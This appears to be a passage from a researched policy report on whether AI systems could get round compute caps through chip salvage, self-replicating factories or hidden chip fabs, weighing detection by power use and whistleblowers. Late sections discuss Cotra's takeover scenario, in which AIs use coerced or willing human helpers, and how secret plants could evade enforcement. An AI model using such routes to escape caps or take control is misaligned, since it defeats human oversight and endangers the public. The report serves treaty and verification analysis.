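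In the repair test, the robot latched onto a spare link. The link it used as a walking stick then shut down the way links do when their batteries run low, let go and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking again a little over six minutes after the test began.

In every physical experiment, a person steered the links from a keyboard, with pre-programmed routines for movements such as crawling. Folding into a tetrahedron was so hard that the team adjusted the track over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. The team also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random, and none produced a tetrahedron. In another experiment, one robot lifted loose links into shape to make a second robot. The team tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement worked three times in ten.

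Each link in these experiments arrives prefabricated and charged, connects from a wide range of angles, and disconnects when it fails. Scrap electronics, by contrast, come in thousands of incompatible shapes held together with screws, glue and solder, and a salvager would first have to work out which parts still worked. The Columbia robot never opened or repaired a broken link. Wyder and colleagues call practical applications "distant but inevitable".

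Designers can, however, make ordinary equipment easier for robots to service. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a cable-free server rack designed so that robots could install servers and swap faulty ones, Robotics and Automation News reports. Robots would need much less dexterity in a data centre full of such racks, but only for swapping finished parts.

### Why the world total cannot grow

Swapping parts requires spares, and without new production every spare comes from an existing machine. A workshop might build one working server from two dead ones. Salvage can enlarge one owner's stock, but worldwide it only moves working chips between owners or repairs dead ones. The total number of working chips can never exceed the number that factories have already made.

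Rebuilt cards with extra memory can hold larger models, but their processors' maximum arithmetic speed stays the same. Using idle hardware for AI would not create new chips. Fortune (2025) describes a proposal by Yardeni Research to link unused chips in homes, offices and cryptocurrency servers into AI networks, which would be slower than a single cluster.

A single owner, however, could grow a great deal by pooling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a search would miss about a million accelerators. An owner with 100 chips who gathered 1 percent of those would have more than 10,000, enough to be detectable by satellite. The total number of hidden chips would still fall. At Titan's failure rate, the million would shrink to about 490,000 over 20 years without repair, or to about 870,000 if repairers fixed four failures in five.

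## How much of itself can a machine make?

A stock of chips can keep growing only if factories build more factories, and without human workers that means machines making copies of themselves. Mathematicians have known since the mid-twentieth century that such copying is logically possible. It is harder to say how much a real machine would still need from outside, and the answer depends heavily on whether one measures those supplies by mass or by the number of chips.

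### Von Neumann's constructor

An old objection says that no machine can copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description in two ways. His scheme has four parts:

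- a constructor, which can build any machine of a certain kind from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order;
- a stored description, which covers the other three parts but not itself.

The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a second constructor, copier and controller. This new machine has no description yet, so the controller starts the copier to duplicate the original, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. If M stands for the three working parts and d(M) for their description, then M + d(M) has produced another M + d(M), which can do the same. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

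*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts that von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part and throws it back if its instruction tape doesn't call for it. For a rigorous proof, he replaced the robot with a grid of identical cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states and responds only to its own state and those of its four neighbours. On this grid he designed a pattern that can perform any computation and construct other patterns, including a copy of itself. One early estimate put the pattern at 100,000 cells or more and its shortest program at about a million bits, or only 125 kilobytes.

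The proof shows that machines can make machines as complex as themselves, but it doesn't cover wear, energy or the supply of parts, which are engineering problems. Freitas and Gilbreath illustrate this gap between proof and practice with a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working, so the first robot has reproduced in a trivial sense. The Columbia team's robots used ready-made links, which made them much closer to this case than to a factory.

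### What closure means

A self-replicating machine's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish several kinds. A factory has materials closure if it can extract every substance it needs from its surroundings, and parts closure if it can make every component it contains. It has energy closure if it can power all this work, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside control. The factory must also make enough of each part in time. One that makes one bearing a week falls short if each copy needs a thousand bearings and has to be ready in a year.

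A factory that can't make bearings needs a bearing-making machine, which may contain other parts the factory can't make. If each missing part adds an average of r new ones, a list of N missing parts grows to N/(1 − r) when r is below one, and grows without end otherwise. A thousand parts become 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 100,000 when r is 0.99. World industry makes all its own machines, so the list must end, but Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

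For materials, they calculate how much soil a factory must process to obtain enough of each element for one kilogram of machine:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. At the assumed 93 percent recovery, a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. If the machine is also 0.1 percent copper, it needs about 75 kilograms to supply the copper. A plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines the total.

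### NASA's 100-ton seed

The most detailed design for a self-replicating factory came from a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the study's leaders planned to avoid full self-replication as too controversial. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone examine it, and four participants, including Freitas, formed their own team. A NASA workshop the year before had estimated that, starting with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a self-replicating one would take less than 20.

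The team designed a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo landings, that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across and make 100 tons of its own components each year. Freitas and Gilbreath give these masses:

| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Guide the mobile robots | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a basalt floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, remove waste | 4.4 |
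| Chemical processing | Extract elements and make chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and machine parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Electronics fabrication | Make chips and other circuits | 3 |
| Assembly and repair | Store, move and join parts | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Direct the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |

The team's total of 63 to 146 tons evidently omits the electronics plant, which an appendix puts at 7 tons instead of 3. The one-year replication time was a working assumption.

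The case for materials closure was fairly good. Restricting the design to 18 elements cut the soil needed to 45 kilograms per kilogram of factory. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram and might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

The case for parts closure was much weaker. A full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team used a general list of machine parts, from bolts and springs to pipes and hoses. The team argued that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of them. The list contains no electronics, which the study treats separately.

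On paper, the seed made everything, including chips. But the team thought it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 percent locally and import the rest, which the literature calls "vitamins". Each 100-ton copy would then need 5 to 10 tons of imports. The team thought the most likely vitamins were light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team also proposed a series of demonstrations on Earth. A robot would first assemble a working copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, and the copy would have to do the same. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore. NASA never funded the programme, but industry had already begun on its easier steps. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 people supervising.

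### Imports that weigh almost nothing

Engineers usually measure closure by mass, which makes sense when the main expense is a rocket launch. A one-ton machine that makes 99 percent of itself needs 10 kilograms of imports for each copy, so 1,000 copies need 10 tons. If the only imports are 100 grams of chips per machine, closure by mass rises to 99.99 percent, and 10 tons of chips are enough for 100,000 copies. But the machine still can't make a working copy without a chip supplier or a stockpile.

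A small stockpile is therefore enough for many copies, but exponential growth uses it up quickly. If every machine keeps copying itself, the first 1,000 copies take about ten doublings and the first 100,000 about 17. Each further doubling needs as many chips as all the earlier machines combined, so a hundred times as many chips would allow only six or seven more doublings. Cutting off the supplier would eventually stop the growth, but by then there might be 100,000 machines.

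*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) proposes a measure that depends less on mass, called the "degree of self-replication". It is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of its parts, or of the most complicated part where the parts differ widely. A bacterium, which assembles itself from fairly simple molecules, might score in the millions, while physical machines so far might score in the tens or hundreds. A robot that imports a microprocessor gets a low score even if it makes all its own steel. The measure's weakness is that the score depends on how one counts complexity, for example by parts, assembly steps or energy.

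For a compute cap, the chips matter much more than the steel. The simple chips that control motors would add little to a count of H100-equivalents, so a factory might obtain them without breaking the cap. But if the factory also imports every AI accelerator, then f, the number of chips made each year in the stock model, is zero however often the factory copies itself. The factory could supply buildings, power and repair robots for hidden accelerators, but it could not make more of them.

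### Postponing the chips

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with much less than 100 tons by landing a set of machines on the Moon that is too simple to copy itself, and letting each generation build a more capable one. The first set weighs 7.7 tons and has excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled remotely from Earth.

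In the model, second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as first-generation ones because they are made from crude alloys. Later generations improve the alloys and add plastics, and autonomy replaces human control. After six generations and about 20 years, the industry needs nothing from Earth. In the slower case, 12 tons landed on the Moon become 156 tons of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, 41 tons become as much as 40,000 tons with up to 100,000 robots.

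Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 percent. Metzger and colleagues propose importing them at first because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of a small industry's capacity. Imports can't continue indefinitely, because the mass of chips needed grows exponentially with the industry. The third generation therefore makes circuit boards but imports the chips. It also builds 80 tons of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories, where the fourth generation installs lithography machines. The fifth generation makes its own chips, which are less dense than those from Earth.

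Metzger and colleagues set targets of 90, 95, 99 and 100 percent for the share of electronics made locally in the last four generations. They justify these targets mainly by expecting rapid progress in robotics. Their spreadsheet model calculates the growth that would follow if robots met the targets, but it does not show that robots could meet them.

Even with those targets, growth depends heavily on printing speed and solar power. The main cases assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, several times the commercial speed of 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speed, one generation of machines could take ten years to build the next. If solar power is available 40 percent of the time instead of 70, the final industry is less than a tenth as large. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough", and they leave out the cost of developing the machines and operating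 them from Earth.

### How fast could the factories double?

On Earth, a robot industry could start with existing factories and buy whatever it couldn't make. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the first doubling of the robot population would take about a year, although one line in an appendix gives "a few years". The estimate assumes today's physical technology, with abundant AI labour to direct it. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

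In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has billions, an obvious error.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their own capital is worth. Forethought expects skilled AI management to make them two to four times as productive, which would cut this to a year or less.

The other calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and Forethought assumes that a robot working day and night would be worth six times as much, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories instead of renting space in old ones raises the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI labour lowers it to about one year.

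Neither calculation measures closure. Manufacturing output includes food, medicines and machine tools, and a factory can't use a dollar of food in place of a dollar of machine tools. The factories also buy materials and components from the rest of the world. If robot bodies could double every year but chip plants took five years to build, the chip plants would limit growth once spare chips ran out. Forethought acknowledges that one slow kind of capital could slow the growth of the rest.

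Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. With a middle value of three and an initial doubling time of one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months, for a 512-fold increase in just over five years. If this pattern continued, growth would become infinitely fast after six years, so some physical limit has to intervene. Forethought puts that limit at days or weeks per doubling, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Such speeds are therefore physically possible, but these animals grow from food that other organisms have already made, and they contain no chips.

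### The difficulty of starting from raw materials

Chirikjian argues that the last gaps are hard to close because a machine that can work with simpler inputs has to be more complex, and a more complex machine has more to reproduce. Adding a laser so that a 3D printer can use local metal, for example, means the factory must also make lasers. He recommends importing light, complicated parts such as computers and lasers, partly because needing them would keep replication under control.

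A machine has more work to do when its materials are disordered. A cube-shaped part can lie in 24 orientations, and if all are equally likely, a robot needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits to identify the part's orientation. If the part looks the same after each quarter turn about one axis, only six orientations are distinct and about 2.6 bits are enough. Designers can therefore make assembly easier with symmetrical parts and tidy trays. Soil is much more disordered than a tray of parts, and the factory has to separate and refine it before it can assemble anything.

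Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, worries about the refining. His paper *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) raises four objections to machines that would copy themselves using material from asteroids on the way to other stars. Methods for concentrating ore rely on gravity, water or air. Smelting needs chemicals and heat-resistant furnace linings, which themselves have to be made in a furnace. The few percent of parts that designers usually leave out are the hardest to make. Finally, the machines would decay over voyages lasting tens of thousands of years.

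The first and last objections apply only weakly to a hidden factory on Earth, which has gravity, water, air and plenty of refined scrap, and would need to run for only decades. A seed factory can also arrive with its first furnace, which reduces the furnace problem, though it then has to replace the linings as they wear out.

Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop as a detailed process flowsheet. The NASA team did part of this work. Freitas and Gilbreath include a flowsheet for extracting metals with hydrofluoric acid, and a method for grinding the resulting alumina, casting it and firing it into heat-resistant parts. But the acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, and the team only listed possible remedies. It also could not specify how to obtain boron, which it needed for electronics.

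Marinko wrongly writes that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 percent closure. The team was quoting earlier work on factories that did not replicate. His main point about closure still holds. Even wire insulation normally comes from a petrochemical industry, and the NASA team's substitute was fibre spun from molten basalt. Marinko considers such inorganic materials brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wires, though a factory on Earth could buy plastic instead.

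An autonomous system under a compute cap could not simply buy AI chips. Marinko calls a modern chip fab "arguably the most complex artifact humanity has built", with tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and thinks that shrinking one to fit a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". One reader who replied was confident that engineers could solve the furnace problem, but called semiconductor manufacturing by far the biggest hurdle. The NASA team had allowed 3 to 7 tons for chip manufacturing.

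## Could an autonomous factory make chips good enough to matter?

One extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That is more than the NASA team's entire seed factory. A factory without people is very unlikely to make an H100 any time soon. It might make a much older kind of chip, but whether that would matter depends on how many of them it takes to break a cap and how much electricity they use.

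### From quartz to an accelerator

Chip-making starts with quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace uses carbon to remove the oxygen. A chemical plant then turns the crude silicon into a gas, distils it and converts it back into a very pure solid. Producers then grow a single large crystal, usually by the Czochralski method, which the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* describes. They melt the silicon in a quartz crucible, dip in a seed crystal and slowly draw it out as silicon freezes onto it. Machines slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, then polish and clean them.

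The crucible touches the molten silicon, so it has to be extremely pure too. The best natural quartz, more than 99.999 percent pure, comes from two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Goodin (2026), in the US Geological Survey summary *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, sees no economic substitute for most uses. In April 2025 China announced 35 million tons of high-purity reserves, but early tests found 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 at Spruce Pine. Manufacturers could also use laboratory-grown quartz, which they mostly avoid because of its price. A factory could therefore do without Spruce Pine if cost didn't matter.

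Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Specialists then turn the design into photomasks, which work like stencils for each layer of the circuit.

The fab then builds the circuit by repeating one cycle many times. It deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. It shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the resist, then applies a developer that leaves gaps in the resist where the pattern should go. The fab etches away the film under the gaps and washes off the remaining resist. At some stages it also dopes the silicon, firing in other atoms to change how it conducts electricity, or flattens the surface with a chemical slurry. Once the transistors (electronic switches) are complete, the fab uses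 the same cycle to lay down the metal wiring that connects them.

All this takes hundreds of steps, which are done in a clean room because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Another plant usually cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and puts the good ones in protective packages. An AI accelerator also needs stacks of fast memory mounted next to the processor. That memory is the most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on world production, according to Epoch AI.

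### The machines a fab has to buy

Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* covers the many tools a fab needs besides the two best-known bottlenecks. The table combines her market shares, which date from about 2021, with the other requirements of each step.

| Step | Main suppliers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals and wafers | Few furnace makers, but fairly simple equipment | Very pure silicon and quartz |
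| Design | American software firms, 96% | Large teams, and technical data from the fab |
| Photomasks | For advanced masks: Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | Repeated inspection for defects |
| Deposition | American firms, 75–100% of most tool types | Clean room, specialised gases |
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV; ASML and Nikon for the older machines below it | Clean room, photoresist, exact settings |
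| Doping | Mainly American firms | Clean room, specialised chemicals |
| Etching | Mostly American and Japanese firms | Clean room, reactive chemicals |
| Packaging with memory | Mainly TSMC; three memory makers | Precise stacking, long tests |

EUV lithography is the only step in the table that depends entirely on one firm, and older chips don't need it. A less demanding plant could also use maskless machines, which draw the pattern directly onto the wafer. Lin describes these as too slow for mass production but economical for prototypes and small runs. But two Japanese firms had 91 percent of the market for the electron-beam type, and one Swedish firm had 97 percent for the laser type.

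An autonomous plant would have to either buy its tools from suppliers that governments already watch or reproduce much of the toolmaking industry before it could make chips. The second option is the hardest form of the parts closure problem.

### How many old chips equal one H100?

The processor in Nvidia's GeForce 8800, a graphics card for gamers, is a well-documented example of an older chip. TSMC made it on a 90-nanometre process, a generation of chip-making technology from the mid-2000s. *The NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GPU* (Lindholm and Oberman, 2007) lists 681 million transistors, a peak speed of 576 billion FLOP/s and typical power use of 150 watts. That speed is for the fastest version, the Ultra, whose clock rate appears in *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008). The ordinary card reached 518 billion FLOP/s, according to HW Museum, an online collection of old computer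 hardware.

One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is about 1,717 times 576 billion FLOP/s. NVIDIA lists the H100's maximum power use as 700 watts. The table counts only the electricity used by the cards or chips themselves.

| Computing power to match | GeForce 8800s needed | Their electricity | Electricity for the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 1,717 | 258 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts |
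| 16 H100s | 27,472 | 4.1 megawatts | 11 kilowatts |
| 10,000 H100s | 17.2 million | 2,600 megawatts | 7 megawatts |

The comparison slightly understates what the old node can do. The GeForce 8800 calculates with 32-bit numbers, while the H100's rating is for 16-bit numbers and relies on special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 reaches only 67 trillion FLOP/s, which 116 of the old cards could match. So a factor of about 15 in the gap comes from the newer chip's design and lower precision. A modern designer could recover some of that at 90 nanometres. If the designer recovered all of it without using more power, 1,861 chips drawing 280 kilowatts would match sixteen H100s. That assumption is very generous, since matrix circuits also need transistors and power.

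Even so, the electricity is a serious problem for anyone trying to hide. A site drawing 10 megawatts, roughly the size that satellites reliably find, could power 10,000 H100s. If it were filled with GeForce 8800s instead, it would have the computing power of 39 H100s, or about 570 with the generous redesign. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly estimated that doing cutting-edge AI work on older AI chips is at least ten times slower and more expensive overall, largely because of their energy use.

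The old chips would also be slow for training. A cluster of them matching sixteen H100s, running at half its theoretical speed, would take about four years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s could finish in two years by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. A run a hundred times larger would take the old chips about 400 years.

Making enough chips would be easier than powering them. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 120 chips the size of the GeForce 8800's processor, so making 27,472 of them would take about 230 wafers if every chip worked. A tiny plant completing ten wafers a week could finish those in under six months, though the hard part would be getting any chips to work at all.

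### Memory and communication

Counting FLOP/s still overstates how useful the old chips are. Together, 1,717 GeForce 8800s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, 16 times as much as an H100, but each card holds only 768 megabytes. A model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It fits easily in the H100's 80 gigabytes but would have to be split across at least three of the old cards. Training needs several times more memory to store intermediate results.

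Cards that share a model must keep exchanging those results. The H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, and a special link to neighbouring H100s carries 900 gigabytes per second. The GeForce 8800's connection to the rest of its computer carries about 4 gigabytes per second, according to HW Museum. Moving data between two GeForce 8800s could therefore take about 800 times as long as moving it within one H100, and cards in different computers would also have to wait for the network.

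Suppose that H100s do useful work half the time and the old cards, which spend more time waiting, do it only a tenth of the time. Matching sixteen H100s would then take about 137,000 cards and up to 21 megawatts, not counting the host computers, network equipment and cooling. Cards would also break down. Even the original 27,472 would have two or three failures a day at the rate of serious faults on the Titan supercomputer, 3.5 percent a year.

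A new design could include faster links and more memory. But memory chips need a different manufacturing process from the one used for processors, so the factory would have to be able to run both processes or find a supplier.

### Computing without transistors

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has been designing a self-replicating machine for the Moon that uses no transistors. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes there, but not transistors. Inside a vacuum tube's airless glass or ceramic shell, a hot tungsten electrode gives off electrons, a nickel electrode attracts them, and a nickel grid between the two controls the current. Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* points out that tubes need only a handful of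 materials, all available on the Moon.

Vacuum tubes are also bulky. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), note that even a modest processor for simple devices contains 2,200 logic gates, circuits that each carry out one logical step, while a modern computer has about 500 million. They therefore replace the general-purpose processor with many small, single-task analogue circuits. The program is stored in magnetic core memory, which holds each bit in the magnetic direction of a tiny ring. A 3D printer reads the program and prints the circuit it describes.

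Each circuit is a simple neural network in hardware. An artificial neuron adds up the voltages it receives and switches its output when the sum passes a threshold. Engineers set the connection strengths beforehand, and the finished circuit can't learn, which Ellery and Eiben intend partly as a safety measure. They had tested the idea with two neurons, enough to steer a small desktop robot around obstacles. They suggest a roundworm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons, as a possible minimum for robust, simple behaviour.

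By then they had almost finished printing an electric motor but had not yet printed a vacuum tube. More recently, *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports making aluminium wire for 3D printers from simulated lunar soil. A €155,000 project involving the Danish Technological Institute also aims to print conductive wire, which could be used for antennas, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Researchers turn lunar soil into moon made electronics*. Wires are necessary, but they can't switch or amplify a signal.

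Printed tubes could help a factory run its own motors and excavators without imported chips, but they would be almost useless for AI on the scale that caps cover. Replacing every transistor in a GeForce 8800 would take 681 million tubes. At one watt each, they would draw 681 megawatts and run far more slowly than the original. Matching the memory of one H100 would take 640 billion magnetic rings.

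### Knowledge that isn't in the manuals

Running a chip factory takes detailed knowledge as well as machines. Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, and Lee estimates that a restart might take decades because of what the workers know. He imagines thousands of people in Taiwan with very specific knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

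Such details matter because small losses at each step compound. If each of n steps leaves a chip undamaged with probability p, the share of chips that work at the end is p^n. With 500 steps, 61 percent of the chips work if the success rate at each step is 99.9 percent, but fewer than 1 percent work if it is 99 percent. A team that follows the textbook and gets every step nearly right could therefore end up with almost no working chips.

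Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, most likely where a lot of money is at stake. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where there is less reason to train an AI for each specialized job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of those jobs together, much as language models learned coding and essay writing from the same broad training. But an AI trained inside a TSMC fab would help a hidden factory only if the factory's owner could obtain it.

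Cotra also thinks AI could learn the work from textbooks and by trial and error, which would avoid that difficulty but take time. A wafer takes weeks to go through all the steps, and a smarter experimenter can't speed up the furnaces much. Better measurements and simulations could reduce the number of attempts, though nobody knows by how much.

Lee's estimate of "decades" is probably too long for a plant that makes older chips in a working economy. Older chips have larger features, which tolerate bigger errors, and the plant could still buy gases and spare parts from people who know how to make them. Lee's thought experiment removes those people too. Neither he nor Cotra cites a test of how quickly newcomers can restart a fab, and Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

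### Automated fabs and new supply chains

Ordinary fabs already need few people for routine work. IAPS calls wafer fabrication "almost fully automated". Machines carry and align the wafers and check them for defects, while engineers and technicians still oversee the process, maintain the equipment and improve efficiency. So the work left for robots is largely diagnosis and repair. Fab machines are much more complicated than servers, and Meta's robots are still learning to swap server cables.

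TSMC is building several fabs in Arizona and investing in Japan and Germany, which will provide some evidence of how well its expertise transfers. Lee suspects that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America may be what limits new production there. If so, replacing the remaining workers with robots would not help much unless the robots had that expertise. But TSMC can send experienced staff to a new site, so even a quick success in Arizona would be little evidence that a plant could succeed without them.

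China offers the best example of chip-making outside the established chain. After American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company turned to a separate manufacturing chain, which made about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Lin cites widespread reports that the Chinese chip-maker SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips with older lithography equipment instead of EUV machines. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are also growing quickly in domestic fabs, according to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*.

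A second supply chain is therefore possible, but China's has a large state and a skilled workforce behind it, and nobody has tried to keep it secret. China still struggles to make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power.

### Could a fab stay hidden?

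Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a secret fab for frontier chips today. If dangerous AI comes to need less compute, they expect a simpler secret fab to become possible but to remain easier to find than the computers it supplied. They give no measurements of a small fab to support that comparison. Electricity figures for old chips suggest that crude manufacture would make the computers easier to find too. Matching sixteen H100s, which could fit in an ordinary room, with 90-nanometre chips would require the power supply of a sizeable data centre. The fab might be harder to identify from electricity records alone, because smelters, paper mills and data centres also draw steady power around the clock.

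A plant might also operate openly, because a factory that legally makes older chips for cars and household appliances could make AI chips on the side. Rules that covered only AI accelerators could miss an old-node processor that nobody had classified as one. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, which would help as long as the factory bought its machines from known suppliers.

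For now, anyone trying to break a cap would get much more compute from existing chips than from making new ones. Roughly 490,000 hidden accelerators might still work after 20 years without repair. If they were all H100s, matching their compute would take more than 800 million GeForce 8800s, which would draw about 126 gigawatts of electricity.

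## How is physical self-sufficiency tested, and how close are present systems?

A system without people would have to run and repair power stations, mines and robot factories as well as chip plants. Ajeya Cotra has proposed ways to define and measure that kind of independence, but the tests laboratories run today cover much smaller jobs, such as carrying a package across an office.

### What counts as self-sufficient

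Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether the AIs and their industry could go on multiplying after every human had died. At first they would only have to avoid shutting down, which would require robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. They could then multiply by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. That would eventually stop working, and further growth would require new chips, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

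The definition of physical self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as skill. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the robots would not be in place if the people died. Cotra accepts this because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of the technology being ready.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she sets three thresholds for any sector of the economy, based on what happens to output when either the people or the AIs disappear. The invented figures below are for a chip plant that makes 1,000 wafers a week with both people and AIs.

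| Threshold | Condition | Wafers a week without people | Wafers a week without AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | 5 | 900 |
| Parity | Losing the AIs costs more output than losing the people | 400 | 300 |
| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave | 1,050 | 100 |

Machines still cannot farm without people, even after centuries of mechanisation. Removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, but removing the people would cut them to zero because no set of tractors and harvesters can get through a season alone.

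Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, toolmakers and power plants. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and installing AI in enough places.

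Adequacy is the most worrying threshold for a compute cap, because a secret chip plant running at 1 percent of normal output could supply a hidden cluster even though it would not be commercially viable. Someone would have to test for adequacy deliberately, since ordinary commerce is unlikely to reveal when a sector reaches it. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could only just manage it, and the same is true of running a fab.

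Even an adequate plant might not support growth. If it made 100 chips a year and 3.5 percent of chips failed each year, the rate of serious faults on the Titan supercomputer, it could maintain about 2,900 chips without repair. An AI population that started with 10,000 chips would shrink towards that level.

### Counting the people an AI population still needs

Cotra also wants someone to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. In her discussion with Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee), she guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, but gave no calculation.

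Even an AI population that still needed hundreds or thousands of people could take over, Cotra argues, with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Needing fewer people would also make a compute cap harder to enforce, because enforcement relies partly on staff reporting secret plants. Suppose each person who knows about a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. If 10,000 people knew, the plant would almost certainly be exposed within the year. If 1,000 knew, it would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret, and if 100 knew, a 90 percent chance.

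But a violator would not have to recruit everyone in Cotra's count. Most of those tens of millions of people mine copper, drive trucks or run power stations for the whole economy, and would keep doing so without knowing that the plant existed. Her measure is therefore a better guide to whether AIs could survive without humanity than to whether they could cheat on a treaty while humanity carried on as usual.

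Lee doubts that the total could fall to thousands. Even if a machine does 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the other 1 percent. The same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces worldwide. He isn't sure whether the total is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

A headcount of the people an AI still needs would also have to record their skills, because an AI could replace a thousand unskilled helpers much more easily than a thousand fab engineers. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and doing whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably, though he expects it to take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse.

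### What laboratories test now

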